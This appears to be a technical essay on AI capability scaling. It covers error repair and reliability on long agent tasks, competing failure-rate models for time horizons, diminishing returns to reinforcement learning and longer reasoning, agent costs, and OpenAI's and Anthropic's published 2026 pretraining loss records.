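A model with a step accuracy of 99% that repairs 90% of its errors can complete tasks as long as one with a step accuracy of 99.9% that repairs none. Raising the share of errors repaired from 80% to 90% doubles the horizon length, just as halving the error rate would, and this can happen without any change in pretraining loss.

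Small models are still poor at correcting their own errors. In *ReflectPO* (2026), Qwen3-8B carried out long tasks on two benchmarks of software tool use while a stronger model judged every step. Errors appeared in 79% of runs on one benchmark and 96% on the other. Qwen3-8B later repaired 19% of its wrong steps. By the formula, that repair rate would raise a horizon length of 69 steps to only about 85.

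Agents often fail to repair mistakes even when they have the information to do so. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) studied 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, using Anthropic's Claude to annotate the complete logs. The original mistake typically came about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the mistake before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample includes only failed runs, it doesn't show how often agents catch a mistake and go on to succeed, but it suggests that better use of the available evidence could rescue many runs.

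There are signs that AI models are getting better at adapting to their mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's 2025 paper on the time horizon, compared failed runs by an early version of GPT-4 with those of a newer model. The newer model was markedly better at changing its approach instead of repeating actions that had not worked.

A developer can also build error correction around a model. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. They made a separate call to a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every move, and told it only the strategy, the previous move and the current position. For each move, they kept sampling answers until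 one was ahead of every other by k votes. If there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

If each step is 99% accurate, requiring a lead of three votes cuts the chance of a wrong move from one in a hundred to about one in 970,000. This raises the horizon length from 69 steps to about 670,000 and takes slightly more than three calls per step. The system completed the puzzle without an error. The required lead grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total number of calls grows slightly faster than the number of steps.

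This result suggests that a model that makes occasional mistakes can still complete long tasks, at least under favorable conditions. Meyerson and colleagues knew in advance how to divide the puzzle into steps, supplied a correct strategy and could tell at once whether two answers agreed. Voting also fails if the model keeps making the same mistake, so they discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these often occurred alongside shared errors.

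Sinha and colleagues got only small gains from voting in their running-sum task. One likely reason is that their models still worked through a growing conversation, whereas each call in the Hanoi system started a new one. *LEAD* (2026) also concludes that stable performance on a long task requires dividing it up, even with larger models. Many real projects do not come divided into small steps with answers that can be compared, so it is unclear how widely the method applies.

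### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

In the formula, every step is equally likely to fail. Ord (2025), the philosopher who described the scaling paradox, tested a similar idea on METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* He proposed that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate would then fall exponentially as tasks get longer, and the 50% time horizon would be its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

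Ord's explanation was that a long task consists of many subtasks and that failing any one of them fails the whole. This is the same arithmetic as the horizon length, with human minutes in place of steps. If the failure rate per minute is constant, the 80% time horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports 80% horizons that are a sixth to a quarter as long as the 50% ones, a wider gap than a constant failure rate would produce.

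In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts a newer analysis that fits METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the risk of failure change during a task:

Success rate = e^(-(t/c)^k)

Here t is the length of the task, c sets the overall scale, and k describes how the risk of failure changes during the task. A k of 1 gives a constant risk, and a lower k means the risk falls as the task goes on. Estimates of k for AI models cluster around 0.6 and have changed little over the years, while the estimate for people is about 0.37. AI models have improved almost entirely through a lower risk of failure throughout the task.

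*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers another explanation, which treats a task's length as a measure of its difficulty, much like the strength of an opponent in a game. In a Bradley–Terry model, each player's chance of winning is that player's strength divided by the two players' combined strength. If an AI model's strength is its 50% time horizon, h, then its chance of succeeding at a task of length t is h/(h + t). This explanation makes longer tasks harder but doesn't require small errors to accumulate over a chain of subtasks.

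The three curves give these success rates:

| Length of task, compared with the 50% time horizon | Constant risk | Falling risk (k = 0.6) | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sixteenth | 96% | 88% | 94% |
| One-quarter | 84% | 74% | 80% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| 16 times | 0.002% | 3% | 6% |

The constant-risk and falling-risk models differ most at very high and very low success rates. For an agent with a 50% time horizon of one hour, the 99% horizon would be about 52 seconds if the risk is constant, but only about 3 seconds if it falls. Ord therefore regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain, which is a problem because much useful work requires that level of reliability.

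Experience suggests that AI agents can do some very long tasks that would be almost impossible if their risk of failure stayed constant throughout. *i underestimated ai capabilities again* describes agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, jobs that would take people weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured time horizons would have suggested. These jobs were unusually well specified, so they may overstate the agents' ability.

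Yet a falling curve does not prove that agents become safer as they proceed, because the overall failure rate can fall while the risk within each task stays the same. For example, suppose an agent starts with equal numbers of hard and easy tasks, and each hour it fails half of the remaining hard ones and a tenth of the remaining easy ones. It fails 30% of all its tasks in the first hour, 24% of those that remain in the second, and 19% in the third, because the hard tasks drop out faster.

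Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this problem is general. If the 80% time horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, as in METR's data, then tasks whose risks are constant but differ from task to task could produce METR's fitted curve exactly, and so could tasks in which the risk rises as the agent proceeds. No amount of data on finished tasks of different lengths can distinguish these possibilities without further information, such as repeated attempts at the same task or a record of where each attempt went wrong.

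Zhao tested Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, on chains of simple arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next calculation. The model attempted each chain at 24 steps and again at 48, with the first 24 steps identical. It got those first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short runs but only 573 of 800 long ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b showed a larger drop in a similar test. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions. A model can therefore be more likely to fail the same step when it is part of a longer task, which the horizon-length formula rules out. For these models, the formula would overstate the length of task they can complete, given their accuracy on short tasks.

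Repeated runs of the same task give a different reason to doubt the formula. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian, which found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. If runs of the same task differed only by chance, the figure would be about 60%. Many failures therefore probably happen because the task requires something the model cannot do at all, rather than because the model slipped on one of many steps it can usually manage. Greater care on familiar steps would help little with those tasks, since the model would still have to learn the part it is missing.

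## Do reinforcement learning and longer reasoning escape diminishing returns?

Since late 2024, developers have gained a great deal from reinforcement learning (RL) and from inference compute that lets a model reason at length before it answers, neither of which pretraining loss measures. Both have diminishing returns, but developers had spent so little on them before that the first few tenfold increases were cheap. People disagree about what will happen now that further increases are expensive.

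### Why a straight line is still a diminishing return

To track gains from RL, researchers set some problems aside and check at intervals what share of them the model can solve. To track gains from inference compute, they leave the model as it is and vary how much it may write. They usually plot the score against the logarithm of compute, as OpenAI did for o1, and often get something close to a straight line:

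R = a + b·log10(C)

Here R is the score, C is the compute, and b is the number of points that each tenfold increase in compute adds. If b is 15, going from 1,000 to 10,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) adds 15 points. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 adds another 15 but takes ten times as many extra hours.

### Ceilings and straight lines in RL

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours finding out how RL gains depend on compute. In most experiments they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems, holding back 1,000 of them as a test. Every 100 training steps, the model tried each test problem 16 times. Its average success rate followed an S-shaped curve:

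R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R0 is the score at the start and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For their best method, which they call ScaleRL, B came out at about 2. This table uses that value with an invented starting score of zero, a ceiling of 60% and a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours:

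| GPU-hours | Score | Gain from the last doubling, in points | Gain per extra 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 3.5% | | |
| 5,000 | 12.0% | 8.5 | 3.4 |
| 10,000 | 30.0% | 18.0 | 3.6 |
| 20,000 | 48.0% | 18.0 | 1.8 |
| 40,000 | 56.5% | 8.5 | 0.4 |
| 80,000 | 59.1% | 2.6 | 0.07 |

A straight line through only the scores from 5,000 to 20,000 hours would reach 66% at 40,000. Returns per hour rise slightly at first. With B equal to 2, they peak when the model has made a quarter of its total gain, then fall. The early part of the curve is the least certain, because Khatri and colleagues left roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits.

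They tested the formula by training the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. This is good evidence that the curve holds over one doubling of compute, but developers planning a tenfold increase would have to extrapolate much further.

Some changes to training can raise the ceiling. With one earlier method, doing the calculations in the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 also raised it, but slowed early progress. Many other popular adjustments changed only how fast the model approached its ceiling, and some methods that looked best in short runs had lower ceilings than their rivals. A larger model, Llama-4 Scout, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model's final score with a sixth of the RL compute.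 A developer whose RL run has flattened can therefore start a new run with a higher ceiling, but using a larger model means paying for more pretraining.

Gains from RL flatten partly because a model runs out of problems it can learn from. RL trains a model by comparing its good attempts at a problem with its bad ones, so a problem it always or never solves provides no signal. *MAI-Thinking-1*, a June 2026 technical report from Microsoft AI, describes making up to 128 attempts at each problem and training only on problems the model solved between 10% and 80% of the time. As a model improves, its developer has to keep finding harder problems with answers a program can check. Microsoft's team began with 4.87 million public code changes linked to reported issues, but only 265,617 yielded programming tasks that passed its automatic checks.

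The same report describes "log-linear" gains over thousands of RL steps, starting from a model that had never seen written reasoning. The finished model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. This suggests that RL can keep helping for a long time, but it is weaker evidence about the shape of the curve than the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, because Microsoft's team kept changing the run. They raised the output limit from 8,000 tokens to 128,000, switched to newer pretrained models and restarted after several collapses. Each step also takes more compute as answers get longer, so a line that is straight when plotted against the logarithm of steps would flatten if plotted against compute.

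In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model twice, once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics and programming. After 200 steps, an S-shaped curve and a straight line fit the results almost equally well. They then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the other began to level off, as the S-shaped curve predicted. Both formulas were less reliable for programming and planning tests than for mathematics.

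Their results also bear on whether RL gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more often. On most of the mathematics tests, RL made the models more likely to solve a problem at the first attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in 1,024 attempts. On a planning task called BoxNet, which the original Qwen3 model rarely solved, RL on mathematics raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% at the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts. About 13% of the trained model's answers used an approach that did not appear in 16 answers from the original model, though a larger sample might have included some of those approaches. If RL mostly brings out approaches that a model already has, pretraining will largely determine the limit of what it can do.

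### How much RL is worth how much reasoning?

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Ord estimates from OpenAI's charts for o1 that using 100 times the inference compute raised the model's score on competition mathematics from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times the RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL would take 10,000 times the compute. The training curve for o3 is roughly consistent with this, rising from 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold.

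Ord concludes that ten times the RL compute is worth about as much as letting a model write three times as many tokens. The next models fit this rule. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL compute as o1, and o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match o3. The gap between o3 and GPT-5 is similar on two other benchmarks, although Ord only assumes that GPT-5 had another tenfold increase in RL compute.

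Ord also estimates that matching the improvement between two GPT generations through RL alone would take about a million times as much RL compute. This is much more speculative, and Ord calls it an educated guess. It combines the RL estimate with older estimates of how pretraining trades off against inference compute, one of which comes from board games.

One reason for poor returns is that RL gives a model little information to learn from. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, also by Ord, calculates that each token of text still provides a few bits of new information when pretraining is well under way. An RL attempt may run to 10,000 tokens, but its single pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit. Bits can differ greatly in value, though, and learning whether a proof works may help a model more than learning which of two synonyms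 an author chose. We therefore can't predict how much ability RL will add from the number of bits alone.

RL and inference compute are complements as well as substitutes, because RL teaches a model to make good use of long reasoning. In Ord's comparison of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 and its reasoning successor, 3.7, RL brought a modest gain when both models wrote the same amount. It also let 3.7 benefit from writing about 30 times as much, which brought a much larger gain.

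### Gains without a lower pretraining loss

GPT-4o and o3 are not the only models that differ widely in ability despite similar pretraining losses. In December 2026, Kaplan compared the losses that OpenAI had published, which it measured on its own code, with scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, lists the approximate figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
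|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI improved mainly through more pretraining, has a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o and scores 10 points higher. The reasoning model o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller gain of the same kind, scoring 130, 133 and 140 with similar losses. Epoch AI found that the best non-reasoning models gained only about 6 points a year on its original version of the index, so a 22-point gain in the 11 months between GPT-4o and o3 is large by comparison.

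We cannot tell from these figures how much of the gain came from RL itself, because the reasoning models also use far more inference compute per answer and their developers may have changed other parts of the training. Still, someone who watched only the pretraining loss would have missed one of the largest improvements of the period.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026), looked for the same effect in 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each pretrained base model's perplexity, or how well it predicted text, on code too recent for any of the models to have seen, then fitted a formula that predicts the ECI score from perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by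 13.3 points a year overall, so the gains at fixed perplexity were 52% as fast, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The result barely changed when Ivanov used web text instead of code.

Subtracting one rate from the other leaves about 6.4 points a year for improvements that come with lower perplexity, close to the 6 points a year that Epoch AI found for non-reasoning models. The two estimates cover different models and periods, so the agreement may be partly luck, but it fits the idea that RL and longer reasoning roughly doubled the pace of improvement.

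The release date in Ivanov's formula stands in for all improvements other than perplexity, including RL, inference compute and better training examples. Some open-weight developers may also have trained on the output of stronger closed models, which would let them gain ability without doing all the RL behind it themselves. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading closed models.

### Was it a one-time boost?

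RL's poor returns did not matter much while it was a tiny part of the training bill. Suppose that a developer spends 1% as much compute on RL as on pretraining, and then repeatedly multiplies the RL compute by ten. By Ord's rule, each step is worth the same as tripling the length of the model's reasoning, but the price changes completely:

| RL compute, as a multiple of pretraining compute | Total training compute | Growth in the total from the last step |
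|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

The first tenfold increase in RL compute raises total training compute by 9%, while the last raises it nearly tenfold. Once RL makes up most of the training compute, a developer can increase it only about as fast as the whole training budget. If budgets grow fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes 20 months. Only seven months passed between OpenAI's announcement of o1 and its release of o3, which used about ten times as much RL compute. By this reasoning, RL's yearly contribution should fall to roughly a third of what it was, unless developers find more efficient methods.

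The available figures suggest that developers increased RL compute quickly. Khatri and colleagues note that the RL run for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model from January 2025, used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. Six months later, Elon Musk's company xAI showed a chart in which Grok 4's RL compute roughly equalled its pretraining compute. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind, and expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5 before cheap RL scaling ended. That would put the slowdown in 2026.

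Overall progress did not slow down that year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that METR's time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months in November. This counts against any forecast that AI as a whole would stall when RL became expensive, but not necessarily against Ord's claim about RL. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in early 2026, so gains from pretraining may have offset slower gains from RL. Ivanov's data cannot show whether this happened, because the formula assumes a constant yearly gain at fixed perplexity and would not show a slowdown in the last few months.

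In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's pace on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's speed-up was the same RL boost arriving later. If so, the industry's pace in 2026 partly reflects a gain that Anthropic can make only once. However, nostalgebraist also says that progress after each speed-up stayed roughly steady at the faster rate. If OpenAI's boost had come only from multiplying a tiny RL budget, it should have faded by now. Developers keep their RL spending largely secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether better methods, larger models or still more RL compute sustained the faster pace.

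### What long reasoning costs to run

Ord expects developers to rely more on inference compute as RL becomes too expensive to scale, which would raise the cost of every answer. If a model needs 30 times as many tokens to reach its best score, each answer costs about 30 times as much at the same price per token.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord estimated what agents cost per hour of human work, using a METR chart of the time horizon each model reached at different levels of spending and dividing the spending by the time horizon. At their most economical, the agents cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) and $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Beyond that point, returns to spending shrank quickly. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so the total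 cost rose about 25 times while the time horizon less than tripled. At its full time horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour. Ord read this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, but warned that the chart covered few models and that its prices for o3 and GPT-5 were estimates based on o1.

A more basic problem with these hourly figures is that the chart shows the most an agent was allowed to spend on any task, which can be far more than it spent. A model's 50% time horizon also depends on its successes on tasks longer than the horizon. Reaching a two-hour horizon may therefore require a budget large enough for some four-hour tasks, and dividing that budget by two hours overstates the hourly cost. Based on METR's token counts and public prices, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. On the chart, reaching a time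 horizon in that range takes a budget of more than $10.

By the same method, recent leading models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that share has not risen as the tasks have become longer. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the time horizon has doubled about every three months. These figures leave out failed runs, and models may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of a given length, so the true cost is higher. Still, increased spending is unlikely to explain most of the growth in time horizons.

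Price trends also depend on whether a user wants the newest model or a fixed level of ability. OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5.1, $14 for GPT-5.2 and $15 for GPT-5.4. But according to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), Epoch AI's Jean-Stanislas Denain replied to Ord by estimating that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold each year. At that rate, a 30-fold increase in the cost of an answer would disappear in about 18 to 25 months, though a user who always wants the best available result would keep paying for long reasoning.

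Costs do climb steeply when someone gives an agent tasks well beyond its time horizon and pays for repeated attempts. Suppose that each attempt costs 3% of what a person would charge for the task, whatever its length. At the 50% time horizon, a success costs 6% of the human price on average. With the falling-risk curve that Ord now accepts, an agent succeeds at about 20% of tasks four times as long, so a success costs about 15%. At 16 times the horizon, it succeeds less than 3% of the time, and hiring the person is cheaper. Even these figures assume that recognising a success costs nothing and that each attempt is independent of the others. In METR's data, repeated runs of the same task usually either all succeed or all fail, so paying for another attempt will often achieve nothing.

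## Did pretraining hit a wall?

From late 2024 through most of 2025, many people in the AI industry believed that pretraining had stopped producing better models. Loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published at the end of 2026 show pretraining improving quickly again. But OpenAI's loss had barely moved for almost three years before that, so the suspicion of a stall had some basis.

### The disappointments of 2024 and 2025

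Talk of a wall spread in November 2024, when the press reported that OpenAI's Orion model had fallen short of the company's hopes. Ilya Sutskever, who had co-founded OpenAI and since left, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Sam Altman wrote on social media that there was no wall. Neither gave figures for loss or compute, so readers could not tell from their statements whether OpenAI's results were worse than its scaling law predicted.

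OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and Altman warned that it was expensive and would not lead the benchmarks. It was a solid improvement on GPT-4o, but it came after o1, which had already made a larger gain through RL and longer reasoning. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, its team preferred to judge the model by loss instead of benchmarks, because small improvements in loss can produce disproportionately large changes in behavior.

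GPT-5 followed in August 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) called it "a significant leap in intelligence", but many users and reviewers thought the change was modest. GPT-5 was probably a poor test of the scaling law, because OpenAI does not seem to have scaled up its pretraining compute. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5.

In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, the AI researcher Sara Hooker argues instead that the relationship between compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. Hooker points out that small recent models now beat much larger, older ones. For example, Meta's LLaMA-3 8B outscored Falcon 180B, which was released only seven months earlier and has more than 20 times as many parameters.

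Falcon also took about five times as much training compute. The 2022 formula predicts a loss of 1.88 for Falcon and 1.95 for LLaMA-3 8B, so it wrongly ranks Falcon as the better model. The most likely reason is that Meta had better text and better methods, which a scaling law holds fixed. Hooker's examples therefore show that a developer can move to a better scaling curve, not that models fell short of the old one. They also show that size is a poor guide when comparing models from different years. More compute still helped on the new curve, as Meta's larger LLaMA-3 models beat the 8B one.

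### OpenAI's loss record

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models, which are pretrained models that have not yet undergone RL. It measured all the losses on the same code, taken from its own codebase and kept out of the models' training data. Pachocki said that publishing the losses would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but that the industry urgently needed shared safety measures.

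The news reports *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) and *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026, in Chinese) list some of the values. The last column below converts each loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

| Model | Date | Loss | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% |
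| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 differed little from GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. On this evidence, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from RL and longer reasoning, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. Raschka takes the record as confirmation that pretraining is "not plateauing, but it's boring", a description that fits 2026 better than the years before it.

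Cotra and Denain fitted two joined straight lines to the data, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after it. At the earlier rate, the improvement in the nine months after the break would have taken more than five years. The later rate is about seven times the earlier one, but Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted. A straight line also doesn't show that loss fell unevenly in the early years, mostly in a single step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

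Loss can stay flat while research advances. GPT-4 cost $60 per million output tokens at launch, and GPT-5.2 cost $14. OpenAI may have used much of its progress to build models that predicted text about as well as GPT-4 but were much cheaper to run. If a developer does this, its models' loss will stay flat over time even if its scaling law holds exactly.

GPT-4.5 is harder to reconcile with the scaling law, because OpenAI did try to scale it up. The unreleased model reached a loss of 0.732 on this code, so the floor is at most that, and GPT-4's reducible loss was at least 0.18. If GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, then with the 2022 exponent the reducible loss should have fallen by 30%, or at least 0.05. It actually fell by about 0.03, which with the same exponent would take less than four times the compute.

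So OpenAI may have had good reason to be disappointed with Orion. But the tenfold figure is an assumption, and the exponent comes from DeepMind's text, not OpenAI's code. The two models also tokenized text differently, which alone could account for a gap of 0.02.

### Is the steep fall real?

Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's chart is a measurement artifact, and OpenAI admits that its held-out test set is small. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely. A small sample can easily give the wrong level of loss, but OpenAI scored every model on the same sample, so text that happens to be easy would be easy for all of them. Luck could move one or two points, but it would be less likely to produce the sustained fall that began with GPT-5.3.

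OpenAI's change of tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) is a problem for comparing the early models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokenizer, and OpenAI switched to another with GPT-4o. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and the new one splits it into 900. A model with a loss of 0.91 per token under the old tokenizer has a total loss of 910 on that file. A new model that predicts the file equally well has the same total loss over fewer tokens, so its loss per token is 1.01, which makes it look worse than the old model.

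Unless OpenAI corrected for this, GPT-4o may have improved on GPT-4 by more than the record shows, and part of the flat stretch would be an illusion. But the switch happened in 2024, so it cannot explain the fall in 2026. Another tokenizer change could have lowered the loss, but only if the new tokens were shorter.

Newer models may also have trained on more code, which would help them predict code better even if they had learned little else. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training text as one of the dull details that developers still gain from adjusting. Since the test comes from OpenAI's own codebase, models trained on more code in the same style would have a further advantage.

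The available evidence does not rule out more code in training as the main reason OpenAI's 2026 models improved so sharply. Ivanov found that the choice between code and web text made little difference among open-weight models, but OpenAI could have changed its training text more than those developers did. Scores on another company's code, or on newly written prose, would help test this explanation. If the models improved just as sharply on prose, more code could not be the main reason.

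### A delayed scale-up

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, argues that public information already explains most of the jump. People in the industry widely believed that OpenAI had tried and failed for two years to scale up pretraining. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the break in METR's chart.

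On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and had far more chips than its earlier models had needed. It could then scale up several times in quick succession. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, enough time for one of the largest training runs, which outsiders usually estimate at three to four months. gw calls this account the null hypothesis, without insisting that it is what happened, and criticises METR for leaving it out of the analysis.

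The timing of the larger runs was also predictable. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a 2025 forum comment, predicted that individual AI companies would have one-gigawatt data centers by 2026, and that the effects of the extra compute would become visible in their models.

A rough calculation supports gw. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the floor for its test code, but if it is 0.60, going from GPT-4's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's would take about 70 times as much effective compute under the 2022 exponent, which is one step between GPT generations. If the floor is 0.70, it would take about 2,900 times as much. At the rate Forethought gives, 12-fold a year, effective compute would have grown about 9,000-fold over the same period. Steady scaling could therefore have produced the whole improvement by November 2026, and the surprising part of the record would be the flat stretch before the loss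 fell.

Future changes in loss should help to test this. If OpenAI has only been catching up, the fall in loss should slow once the backlog of research and unused chips runs out, whereas a lasting change in the pace of research would keep it going. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. If loss falls by 0.156 a year from the unreleased model's 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four.

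### Anthropic's curve

If a private failure at OpenAI were the whole story, other developers' losses should not have bent in the same way. On December 4, Kaplan published Anthropic's losses in response to OpenAI's. 机器之心 lists these values, along with scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI for the latest models:

| Model | Date | Loss | ECI (Anthropic's version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
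| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Late 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

METR added a comment on these figures to its analysis. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, without a flat stretch that would make the later fall look steeper.

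The size of Anthropic's speed-up depends on whether the unreleased model is included. From Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, loss fell by about 0.018 a year. It then fell by about 0.025 a year until Mythos Preview, and by about 0.043 a year from there to the unreleased model. But from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, it fell by only 0.02 to 0.03 a year, about the same as before. Companies finish models before they release them, so mixing released and unreleased models exaggerates the final rate.

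These figures weaken the idea that the 2026 improvement was peculiar to OpenAI, but they support gw's claim that the flat years were limited to OpenAI. Three Anthropic models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also had practically the same loss, but OpenAI's pause lasted more than three times as long.

Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 can't be compared directly, because the companies tested their models on different text, and some text is much easier to predict. Their tokenizers may also differ. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4. Even that small gap is uncertain, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal setup and OpenAI's as the public can use them. To compare losses directly, both companies would have to score their models on the same text, which neither had trained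 on, and divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

### What a plot against compute would settle

An invented example shows why it matters that METR's chart plots loss against dates and not compute. Suppose a developer's best loss is 0.90 in 2023, still 0.90 in 2025, and 0.76 in 2026. Here are three possible histories, with training compute given as a multiple of the 2023 model's:

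| What happened | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer put off scaling up | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| The developer found better methods in 2026 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scaling up failed until the developer found better methods | 1 | 100 | 100 |

All three cases produce the same chart of loss against dates. In the first, the developer resumed spending, and one scaling law could fit every point. In the second, the law's curve moved down, so the same compute produced a lower loss. The developer hit a wall only in the third, because a hundredfold increase in compute did not lower the loss at first.

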